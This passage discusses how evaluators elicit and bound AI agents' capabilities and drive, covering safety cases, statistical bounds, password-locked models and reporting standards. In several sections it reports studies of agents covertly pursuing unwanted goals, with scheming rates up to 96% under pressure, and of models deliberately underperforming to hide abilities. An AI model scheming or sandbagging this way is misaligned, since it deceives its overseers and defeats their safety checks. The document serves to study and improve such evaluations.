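In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) tested wording on a longer task, in which agents running GPT-4.1 searched simulated particle collisions for signs of a new particle. They wrote the same request in five ways and ran each version 16 times. Two plain, concise versions did worse than the versions that flattered the agent or claimed that the survival of humanity or the laboratory was at stake. Two of the dramatic versions also used the fewest model calls, so the agents didn't do better by taking more steps. The evidence is thin because a few exceptionally good runs can shift an average over 16 runs, and the versions differed in more than how dramatic they were.

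In a related test, the agents could ask for feedback on their results. When the prompt also told them to reach a score of 20, between 5 and 7 of the 16 runs failed, compared with at most 3 without the target. One agent scored above 15, which specialists would consider high, but kept going because it had not reached 20, and the run failed. A prompt can therefore make an agent persist longer but get worse results. The formula for drive handles this correctly because it counts results, whereas a measure based on tokens or steps would count such a run as a success.

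### The maximum or the spread

The maximum is a natural summary of ability. For drive, it shows how hard a prompt can make the model try, but not how hard the model tries under ordinary prompts. To describe the model's disposition, it makes more sense to measure drive under many ordinary prompts and report the average and the spread.

Suppose model A has a drive of about 0.5 under ordinary prompts and 0.9 under one found by a search, while model B stays between 0.75 and 0.8 whatever the prompt. A has the higher maximum drive, but B will nearly always try harder in everyday use. The average settles to a fixed value as more ordinary prompts are tested, whereas the highest true drive found can only stay the same or rise as the search continues, so it always depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched.

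*EigenBench* (2025) gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour depends on its prompt. It combined five models with five personas, such as a utilitarian and a corporate one, and scored the values each combination displayed. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. Some differences between the models therefore persisted across prompts, though the experiment measured values, not drive. The split also depends on the choice of personas. Five prompts from ordinary users would probably differ less from one another, which would make the model's share larger.

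An evaluator can report both a model's default tendencies and how far prompts can shift them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists tendencies measured under prompts graded from −3 to 3 and without any such prompt. For one model, the values for four tendencies were between −0.20 and 1.11 without the prompts and between 1.67 and 2.66 at the strongest positive setting. A reader who saw only the second set would have thought the model much more extreme than most people would find it.

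The main argument for reporting the maximum is that users will choose strong prompts. Agent developers keep the prompts that get the most work done, and anyone can copy a good prompt once it is published. A prompt that only a careful search could find this month may be part of a popular scaffold next month. On this view, ordinary prompts show only how a model behaves at present, so evaluators should report the most drive that users could plausibly bring out.

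METR's guidelines fit this view, since they treat laziness and giving up with tokens to spare as spurious failures that the evaluator should fix. METR notes that such failures can arise because commercial products and tests call for different behavior, and that users of a widely available model may try many approaches. But METR tre​ats dropping an approach too quickly as a tradeoff, because persisting with a hopeless one is also harmful, and it treats losing sight of the goal as a real failure.

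These guidelines are sensible for measuring ability, because a model that could do something dangerous shouldn't pass a test by giving up. But an evaluator who follows them corrects much of the model's low drive before taking the final score, so that score doesn't show how hard the model usually tries. To measure that, the evaluator has to keep the results from before the corrections.

The reply is strongest for drive towards the user's goal, because users notice when an agent stops early and have a reason to change the prompt. It is weaker for tendencies that users don't want, since users have no reason to look for a prompt that makes an agent work against them. The maximum would still matter for those tendencies if the prompts that make agents useful also made them more likely to pursue their own goals.

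### Prompts and unwanted goals

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues varied the model, prompt, tools and surroundings to study how often agents secretly pursue such goals. Elstner reports that the rate was close to zero in the basic set-ups, reaching at most 3% for one model in one setting. Prompts that the researchers designed to encourage independence and goal-directedness could produce high rates, but passages taken from the scaffolds of real products rarely did. In one case, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 7%.

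A maximum of 59% would describe these agents' ordinary behavior very poorly. The result for real products also counts against the idea that useful prompts bring out unwanted goals as a side effect, although the next generation of scaffolds may push agents harder.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates across 400 scenarios. When the prompt stated no long-term goal, agents covertly pursued an unwanted one in 22 to 32% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt stated a long-term goal, the rate rose to 74–81%. Pressure to succeed added little to the rate.

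These figures can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had misbehaved in a version of it that included a long-term goal and some encouragement. The language model that judged the runs may also have raised the lower rates. Against human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03% and it found every real case, which is possible only if it correctly cleared almost none of the harmless runs in the sample. Its false alarms would distort the rates most where real cases are rare.

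The increase in rates when the prompt states a goal is more informative than the rates themselves, but part of that increase is drive in Everitt and colleagues' sense, since the agent was pursuing a goal in its prompt. The behaviour is unwanted because the agent hid it. With further guidance, four of the five models reached rates of at least 96%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached only 69%. Here, the maximum is a useful measure of how well a model resists pressure, which its behaviour under ordinary prompts can't show.

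UK AISI describes two criticisms of this kind of research. Researchers find the behaviour by deliberately looking for it, so its frequency in ordinary use remains unclear. An agent may also do something alarming for a harmless reason, such as conflicting instructions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the institute's own response, estimates how much each of 12 features of the agent's surroundings, six strategic and six not, changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Its method includes safeguards against circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to measure and to measure it.

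To turn such effects into a forecast, an evaluator also needs to know how often each condition occurs in use. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 59% of runs under one rare combination of prompt and tools and never otherwise. If that combination occurs once in a thousand runs, the overall rate is 0.059%, which is far below the maximum but still means about 590 incidents in a million runs.

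## What a low maximum can establish

Suppose a developer's evaluators search for the best configuration on a dangerous task, and no score exceeds a threshold x. The best configuration's held-out score is a lower bound on what the model can do, but the developer needs an upper bound before releasing the model. Developers can argue for one in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses "inability argument" for a claim that the model is too weak to cause the harm, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

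### The premises of the argument

To get from "we searched and found no score above x" to "the model cannot exceed x", the evaluator needs four premises:

- The set of configurations covers whatever other people will try.
- The search would have found a configuration above x if the set contained one.
- Each run had as large a budget as other people will allow.
- The model was not holding back.

A new scaffold can make the premise about coverage false, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws. *Safety Cases* says a developer's own team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for a task. According to Goemans and colleagues, a limited effort may be enough if the concern is unskilled attackers, but if the attackers are skilled, the team needs to use the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and further training. Evaluators can follow public leaderboards to keep up with new methods, but some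 attackers will keep their improvements secret, and a government may have private data on software flaws to train the model with.

The search's coverage also has to remain adequate for as long as the claim is meant to hold. A developer that keeps the model's weights on its own servers can watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, so the claim has to cover scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

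The premise about the search is false if the search misses a good configuration. Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators continue until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, evaluators would stop only when no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement, but an approach they don't know may still bring one.

METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomous agents recommends a compute budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. For a task that takes an expert 12 hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $2,400. By comparison, AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Even METR's minimum may be too low if success is worth far more to an attacker than the labour the agent replaces.

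The last premise fails if the model refuses, gives up early or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). A longer search may not help, because the same behaviour can lower the score of every configuration. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues wrote in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that leading models already had many of the abilities it requires.

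### A statistical bound and its limits

Statistics can support the premise about the search if the evaluator draws configurations at random. Suppose a share q of all configurations truly score above x. The chance that n random draws miss all of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance equals 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If 60 randomly drawn configurations all have true scores below x, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of configurations drawn the same way exceed x. With 300 configurations, the limit is about 1%.

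Evaluators know only measured scores, which weakens the bound. A configuration with a true score of exactly x has about an even chance of scoring below x when measured. If the evaluator knows only that all 60 measured scores were below x, the bound is therefore about 10%. It returns to about 5% if every measured score is at least two standard errors below x, provided the errors are independent.

Even a 5% limit on the share of configurations that score above x is weak evidence about what a skilled person could achieve, because skilled people don't choose configurations at random. An experienced engineer's first scaffold may be one that a random draw would produce once in a million tries. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the best automated search on Terminal-Bench ended about 15 points below a scaffold that anyone could download. The limit also doesn't restrict how far above x those configurations might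 score. And if 5% of configurations do exceed x, even someone who tries 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding one.

The bound also covers only scaffolds drawn the same way as the 60 tested. If a language model wrote all 60 from the same instructions, that means scaffolds this model would write from those instructions. If the model read the earlier results before writing each new scaffold, the draws aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that a safety case list its simplifications and justify that each is true enough for the decision. Treating scaffolds as random draws is one such simplification, and it is rarely true enough when the concern is a determined attacker.

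### What people could do and what the model might do

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two things an evaluator may want to bound. The first is what people could do with a model through prompting, scaffolding or further training. The second is what the model might do unprompted, when something in its ordinary work triggers dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the tests.

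To put an upper bound on what people could do with a model, the evaluator has a red team play the attackers and try to get the most out of it. This bound depends on the red team having more labour and skill than the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber and probably outperform the terrorists likely to act alone. The red team doesn't have to outdo every programmer in the world, because it can read the same published research as the terrorists. But the comparison holds only while methods stay the same, so the evaluator has to repeat the test as methods improve.

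Comparing skills doesn't work for unprompted behaviour, because nobody is trying to bring it out. The 3/n bound is more useful, since an evaluator can draw a random sample of ordinary use. If the behaviour never appears in 3,000 randomly chosen runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it occurs in at most about 0.1% of runs. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 cases in a million runs. The bound assumes that the evaluator would recognise the behaviour and that future use will resemble the sample.

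Before release, the evaluator can't sample ordinary use, so they have to show that the model won't do better in use than it did in the tests. Redwood Research describes two ways to argue this. The evaluator can test a version of the model that the developer has trained to help with any request, which should remove most refusals. Or the evaluator can train the model on the dangerous task, so that training penalizes holding back.

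Training can also fail for ordinary reasons. There may be too few worked examples, or the model may do better with its own methods than by copying people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to work like the experts could make them worse. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

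### Testing the search where the answer is known

An evaluator can test a search by running it on a model whose ability is already known. METR's elicitation guidelines recommend doing this with a reference model and checking that the score is in line with expectations. If other teams have got 61% from the reference model and the search gets 46%, the search falls at least 15 percentage points short of the model's maximum. The gap could be larger, because 61% is only the best result anyone has found.

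A search may fall further short of the true maximum on a new model than on a reference model. People have had time to publish good prompts and scaffolds for the reference model, which the search can borrow. A token budget that was enough for the reference model may also be too small for the new one.

METR also suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate much weaker ones when the password was missing. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the researchers then try to recover that score without the password.

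Greenblatt and colleagues used further training to recover the hidden ability. On coding and mathematics, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of it, while a multiple-choice knowledge test took a few hundred. When the examples came from a weaker model, scores often stayed far below the level reached with the password, however many examples the researchers used. Rewarding correct answers also worked on coding, but it worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

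These results provide little evidence about searches over prompts and scaffolds. Greenblatt and colleagues call their models a poor fit for testing prompt-based methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resist prompting. If a prompt unlocks one of these models, that may only be because the lock was weak. The test also covers abilities that some prompt could reveal, and it doesn't show whether a search would find better tools or scaffolds.

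Taylor and colleagues made the test harder by adding honest models. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team had to work out which two. The second team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, but one of the hiding models gained less from prompting than an honest one. The team classified only one of the five models correctly when it relied mostly on prompting and reading the models' answers, and two after the rules allowed it to train the models.

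Training was much better at recovering the hidden abilities than at showing which models had hidden them. Training on one correct example of the test task, written by a stronger model, brought both hiding models up to at least their password scores, but it also raised some honest models by 10 points or more. One hiding model gained about 35 points from training, although the password raised its score by only 13. The team kept the stage of training with the highest test score, so selection inflation probably contributed to these gains.

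For an upper bound, a score that is somewhat too high does less harm than one that is too low. The larger problem is that an evaluator testing the most capable model available has no stronger model to write the correct example, and Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that weaker examples may not be enough.

Researchers still test new methods on password-locked models, as in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). But success on a model whose hidden ability is easy to elicit is little evidence that a method is strong, as Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

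A more direct test is to have a second team try to improve on the result. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and recommends this test afterwards. If the second team quickly gains 15 points, the first search was inadequate. If it fails, that failure is more informative than another 60 random draws, because skilled people chose what to try. It is still weak evidence if both teams had the same training and ideas.

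### How large a safety margin should be

The ceiling is below x only if the winner's true score is below x by more than the search shortfall. A safety margin is the distance an evaluator requires between the score and the threshold to allow for this shortfall and for later improvements.

Suppose the best prompt and scaffold found in the search solve 40 of 100 held-out tasks, and the threshold is 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, which leaves a 10-point margin below the threshold for anything the search missed. A shortfall of 15 points, like the one on Terminal-Bench, could put the agent's true maximum above the threshold. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would end at about 45%, leaving a 15-point margin.

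METR's protocol requires the whole interval to be below the threshold. If it isn't, the evaluator can run the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. Repeated runs need a statistical correction, because an evaluator who can stop at any favourable result has more chances to get one by luck.

Past improvements give a rough idea of how large the margin should be. Partly to help set such a margin, METR (2024) measured gains of 8 points from its own GPT-4 scaffolds and about 25 points from OpenAI's later training. Both gains probably look larger because METR dropped some groups of tasks on which an agent had no success. But METR also had limited access to the model and left many obvious techniques untried. Eight points is therefore a rough allowance for modest further work, and too little for years of work by many teams.

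The same number of points can matter more or less depending on where the agent starts. METR's protocol converts scores into a time scale by sorting tasks into seven levels, each with tasks about four times as long as the one before. The evaluator adds up the agent's success rates across the levels to get L, and the time horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's example agents succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0% of tasks, from the shortest level to the longest. Its L is 3.34 and its horizon is 1.7 hours. If later work added 8 percentage points at every level, capped at 100%, the horizon would rise to 3.2 hours, and adding 25 points would raise it to about 10 hours. That last figure is probably an overestimate, because an agent that never succeeds at week-long tasks is unlikely to gain as much on them as on shorter ones.

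A developer can also size the margin by expressing improvements as extra training compute. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary draft that by its own account contains a lot of guesswork, measures each enhancement by the multiple of training compute that would improve the model by the same amount. A cautious developer could require that a model trained with 20 times the compute, the top of AISI's range for elicitation gains, would still be below the threshold. The developer would then need a reliable forecast of how the score grows with compute.

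A score of zero on the dangerous task doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding. *Safety Cases* recommends measuring this by testing the model on easier versions of the task and on its separate steps. A model that can do every step of a cyberattack except one may need only a small improvement to succeed, less than a model that fails at the first step would need.

Developers don't always explain the margins they use. One developer discussed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) mentions a "safety buffer" and plans to test more often or adjust its alert threshold if the buffer becomes too small. The review gives the developer 25% for how it accounts for improvements after training, and asks which improvements and forecasts the buffer is based on. It adds that reasoning models may need a larger margin, because users can often improve them just by giving them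 more computation.

The margin between a model's measured maximum and a dangerous level of capability shrinks as models improve. In 2024, METR suggested that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR's later estimates, made with a different method, put leading models well above one hour. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as potentially strong for weak models but poorly suited to very capable ones. It expects that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would also have some of the dangerous abilities.

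### Inability, low drive or undecided

To interpret a low maximum, the evaluator can combine it with tests of the separate steps and a test of the search:

| Separate steps of the task | Search on a reference model | Verdict on the low maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails some essential steps, even after training on them | Recovers nearly all the known ability | Inability, if the safety margin is large enough |
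| Model does every step well, and also does well when led through them in order | Recovers nearly all the known ability | Low drive |
| Any other result | Any result | Undecided |
| Any result | Falls well short, or no test | Undecided |

A conclusion that a model lacks a capability applies to a stated set of configurations, a stated budget and a limited period. For example, a developer might conclude that criminals with ordinary skills and a few thousand dollars won't get the model above x in the next six months. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but suggest giving each a probability instead. If the four premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were true.

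Before concluding that a model has low drive, the evaluator needs to lead it through the steps of the task, because a model that can do each step may still fail at planning or at keeping track of a long task. A finding of low drive is a poor reason to release a model that could do something dangerous, because one better prompt may be enough to make it finish the task.

If the evaluator was searching for drive, a low maximum means only that none of the prompts tried made the model use all of its ability.

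An evaluation can legitimately end undecided, as METR's did for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In METR's tests, o1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. An evaluator in this position can search further, test the search on a reference model, or treat the model as if it were above the threshold, which is METR's rule when an interval includes the threshold.

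## How evaluators report the effort they spent

When an evaluator reports a low maximum, outsiders can judge the claim only from what the evaluator wrote about the search. If a report gives only a score of 24% on a set of hacking tasks, the score could come from an afternoon with one scaffold or from a year's work by a large team. The year's work would be much better evidence that the model can't do more.

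### What a reader needs to know

Companies usually want high benchmark scores, so readers suspect that a developer tried many configurations and published the luckiest result. The incentive is reversed on tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score makes the model easier to release, and a careless search is the easiest way to get one. METR's elicitation guidelines address part of this problem. They allow evaluators to exclude or repeat runs that failed for spurious reasons, but if doing so significantly lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

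A reader needs eight pieces of information to look for the main errors:

| What the evaluator reports | Error that a reader can look for |
|---|---|
| Configurations allowed | The set leaves out scaffolds or tools that other people will use |
| Configurations tried, with the scores of the discarded ones | Luck inflated the winner's score, or all the candidates were variations on one idea |
| Staff time | A more determined team could easily have done better |
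| Token limits, total tokens and money | Agents ran out of budget before they ran out of ability |
| Split of the tasks | The final score comes from tasks that the search used |
| Selection and stopping rules | The evaluator stopped when the score was convenient |
| Best score at each stage of the search and each token budget | The score was still rising when the search ended |
| Known improvements that nobody tried | The evaluator already had reason to expect a higher score |

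The number of configurations tried has to be read alongside how much they differ. Fifty configurations could be a day's work if they are all wordings of one prompt. Trying more configurations also increases selection inflation, so readers need the held-out score as well. A report on drive should give the same details for both the search on the whole task and the search on the subtasks.

### What the standards ask for

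The most detailed rules on record-keeping are in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 paper from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The paper says evaluators should record each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. They should also record the settings they discarded and the reasons for their final choice. Every log should have a label showing the purpose of the run, such as debugging or the final test. A reader could use these logs to count the configurations and see how the best score grew.

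To keep luck in the search from affecting the final score, the Network suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test. On an agent benchmark with 100 tasks, the final test would have only 20 to 30. With 25 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 20 percentage points either way.

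The paper covers automatically graded tests, mainly multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It excludes agentic evaluations, although the Network says that the paper's practices apply to many of them and refers readers elsewhere for matters such as scaffold design. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it gives evaluators no guidance on reporting a search for drive.

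The Network refers to NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until the end of March 2026 and describes adoption as voluntary. The Network takes three principles from NIST: results should be comparable across models, test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. Comparability can conflict with the search for a maximum, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The Network's solution is to grade every model the same way but allow each its own prompts when the aim is to find out what it can do. Readers then need to know how much work went into each model's prompts.

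Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept firmer obligations. As the International Network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must not be an artefact of how the evaluator ran the test, it must carry over to real conditions, and others must be able to reproduce it. Reproducibility requires the evaluator to record the winning configuration, but that record doesn't show whether the evaluator searched enough for a better one, because another team can exactly reproduce the score of a poor scaffold.

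AISI's elicitation checklist is mainly a guide to running good experiments. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and work through prompting techniques that might help. They share failed and successful attempts in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI describes this as internal knowledge sharing, but the list of failures could also help outside readers see which improvements the evaluator has already tested.

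Because logs don't record what evaluators think is missing, METR asks them to declare in the final report that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough for what the model might achieve with more elicitation, scale or time. The report must also explain why the agent failed in each test run that fell short of the best score, and discuss warning signs such as much higher scores on the development tasks than on the test tasks.

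A third party can check the explanations by reading the run records. For each failure, the reviewer confirms that the guidelines allowed the evaluators to leave it unfixed, for instance because they had tried and failed to fix the same problem on the development tasks. Because the declarations are predictions, METR recommends checking them later by having another team try to improve on the score and by comparing what agents eventually achieve with what the evaluators projected. Over several evaluations, these checks would show which evaluators make reliable declarations.

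McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts and wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks, but they expect it to extend easily to fields such as cybersecurity. Each item has a minimum level and a full-credit level. At the minimum, a developer describes the prompts, tools and scaffold, and how it sampled answers. For full credit, it also states the limits on time or tokens and explains how the team designed the prompts. The developer also has to give results under other test conditions, or state that it tested none.

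STREAM doesn't require a list of every discarded configuration, and its elicitation criteria mention staff time only for attempts to get around safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues also provide sample text that is more informative than the criteria, in which an invented developer reports a core team of six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, plus 120 hours from outside specialists and 40 from subject experts.

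McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum scores across runs to be the most informative in most cases. A maximum means little without the number of runs. In another of their examples, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If the runs differed only by luck, the best of ten would average about 60%, and the best of 100 about 68%. Reporting the number of runs should therefore be a minimum requirement, but STREAM requires it only for full credit.

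### Registering the plan in advance

Even a complete record can mislead if the evaluator decides what counts after seeing the scores. To prevent this, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose in *PREP-Eval* that, before collecting data, evaluators file their goals, methods and planned analysis in a repository that records the date, as researchers in medicine and psychology already do. Evaluators may change the plan later, but the final report has to explain every change. The Network describes a stricter version, in which evaluators also write and approve draft reports of the results before they start setting up the model for testing.

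Before the search begins, an evaluator can register the set of configurations allowed, the budget, the selection rule, the stopping rule and the tasks held out for the final score. The evaluator can't register every individual configuration, because many of them emerge only during the search. The stopping rule is especially important when the result is low, because without one the evaluator could stop early to keep the score down.

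Starace's comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA shows how registering a plan helps readers. Starace planned to leave the models' reasoning modes on, but turned them off because costs had varied unpredictably in pilot runs. Readers who know this will expect the same models to do better with reasoning on. Starace also reports that 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, which left 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level incomplete. Starace did not run a planned test on questions with unpublished answers, which would have helped show whether the models had memorised GAIA's public answers.

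### What METR and developers disclose

METR is unusually open about the effort behind its work on time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models ran in the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. METR developed the scaffolds on separate tasks and ran each agent about eight times on each test task. The paper's plot of success against cost shows most models leveling off far below their token limits.

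Kwa and colleagues call their results "a reasonable lower bound" and add that "some models may have somewhat greater capabilities than we demonstrate". The bound reflects a few weeks of work, which is little compared with what many users of a popular model will put in. Kwa and colleagues also name using more computation during each run as an improvement they left largely untried. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so users could afford to spend much more on each run.

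The extra work on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also make them look better relative to the other models than they would have with equal effort. Several weeks of revisions presumably produced some scaffolds that were discarded, and reporting the scores of those scaffolds would help readers judge how much the extra work mattered.

METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is updated as METR tests new models, describes a similar routine. Staff choose a scaffold on a small development set, from options such as ReAct, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and fix spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set, and check for cheating and for runs with too small a token budget. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. This includes restarts and repairs, so it doesn't show how long staff spent looking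 for a good scaffold.

METR has also published an unsuccessful attempt to improve on its results. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither developer's scaffold outperformed METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This makes the lower bounds more informative, because well-resourced teams built the alternatives. But the result may not hold for other tasks, since Claude Code did help Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro.

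METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks in METR's old testing software and the new software it adopted. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old software, where o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in the new. METR considers this reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On an enlarged set of tasks, o3's estimates were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes. Together, these comparisons show that changing the software may noticeably change an estimate, but doesn't always do so.

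Developers' own reports, often called system cards, tend to be less informative. McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these reports frequently omit basic details of method. Readers may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability, poor elicitation or active safeguards. In its report on o3, OpenAI made a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. The change may have improved the test, but outsiders need a clear account of it to interpret the new scores.

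OpenAI's report on o1 shows why a developer should publish results for more than one version of a model. On two chemical and biological tests, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to answer anything may make it less capable. A developer that tested only the version without safeguards could therefore underestimate the model's maximum capability.

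Carro and colleagues examined more recent system cards from some of the largest developers. They found very little about why the developers had chosen their benchmarks, or whether they had run others and left out the results. Their main worry is that a developer may report only flattering results. For dangerous abilities, where low scores are the flattering ones, a developer could do this by leaving out the benchmark or scaffold with the highest score.

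### Cost, secrecy and misuse

Detailed reporting takes time, and developers often test new models under pressure from a commercial launch. The International Network recognises that evaluators with small budgets will have to prioritise, but it doesn't specify which practices they should keep. Recording a search takes much less work than extending it, because testing software can automatically log each configuration with its score and token use. Planning ahead may even save time, as Carro and colleagues say AISI has found with preregistration. Testing the search on a reference model or hiring a second team is expensive. An evaluator who can't afford either can say so, so that readers know nobody has measured the search shortfall.

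Developers may also want to keep their scaffolds secret from competitors. This is a weak reason to withhold the number of configurations, the hours worked and the tokens used, because these figures reveal little about how a scaffold works. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show more revealing details to an independent third party and publish its statement on how rigorous the elicitation was.

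Such a statement is weaker evidence if the developer controls what the third party can publish. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's public account. METR discloses this at the start of the account, so readers can allow for it, but they can't know whether METR would otherwise have written something different.

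Misuse is a more serious objection, because a full account of how to get the most out of a dangerous model is partly a set of instructions. Even a short remark can help an attacker, such as the developer's comment in one of STREAM's examples that the model's best run came from a prompt with a more academic framing. A list of promising improvements that nobody has tried would help attackers as well as readers.

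McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report and sharing them instead with a body such as a government AI security institute. The public report can still include the scores, the amount of effort spent and a rough estimate of how many points the untried improvements might add. Readers would have to rely on the institute to judge whether the evaluators had tried good ideas.

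### One low result, reported twice

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Its report might contain one sentence:

> The model solved 24% of the tasks, well below the threshold of 40%.

The margin appears to be 16 points. With the effort disclosed, the report might read:

> The agent solved 24% of 200 held-out tasks (95% interval: 18% to 30%). Two engineers spent three weeks each on the search. They could change the prompt, scaffold and tools, but not the model's weights. They tried 24 configurations once each on 200 other tasks and kept the 22nd, which had the highest score, 29%. The others scored between 12% and 28%, and an appendix lists all 24. The engineers had registered the number of configurations and the selection rule in advance. On the search tasks, the chosen configuration solved 25% within 1.25 million tokens per attempt,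 27% within 2.5 million and 29% within 5 million, the largest limit tested. The 5,000 runs cost about $5,000. The same procedure brought a reference model to 46%, while other teams have reached 55% with that model. The engineers think a public scaffold that came out during the tests might help, but they did not try it.

The drop from 29% to 24% is unsurprising, because luck alone would have inflated the winner's score by about 6 points if all 24 configurations were equally good and their errors independent. Finding the best configuration late is only weak evidence that the search ended too soon, because the best of 24 would be among the last three one time in eight if the order didn't matter.

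The token limits are a bigger concern. The score was still rising by 2 points with each doubling of the limit, so three more doublings, to 40 million tokens, might add 6 points. The search also fell at least 9 points short on the reference model. If it fell 9 points short on the new model too, both corrections would raise the estimate from 24% to 39%, one point below the threshold. Sampling error could add another 6 points.

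This sum is rough. It may be too high, because the two allowances could overlap if the small token limit contributed to the poor result on the reference model. It may also be too low, because the search may have fallen further short on the new model. The developer can't yet conclude that the new model's maximum is below 40%. A larger token limit would be cheap to test. If the cost rose in proportion to the limit, 200 runs with up to 40 million tokens each would cost about $1,600.
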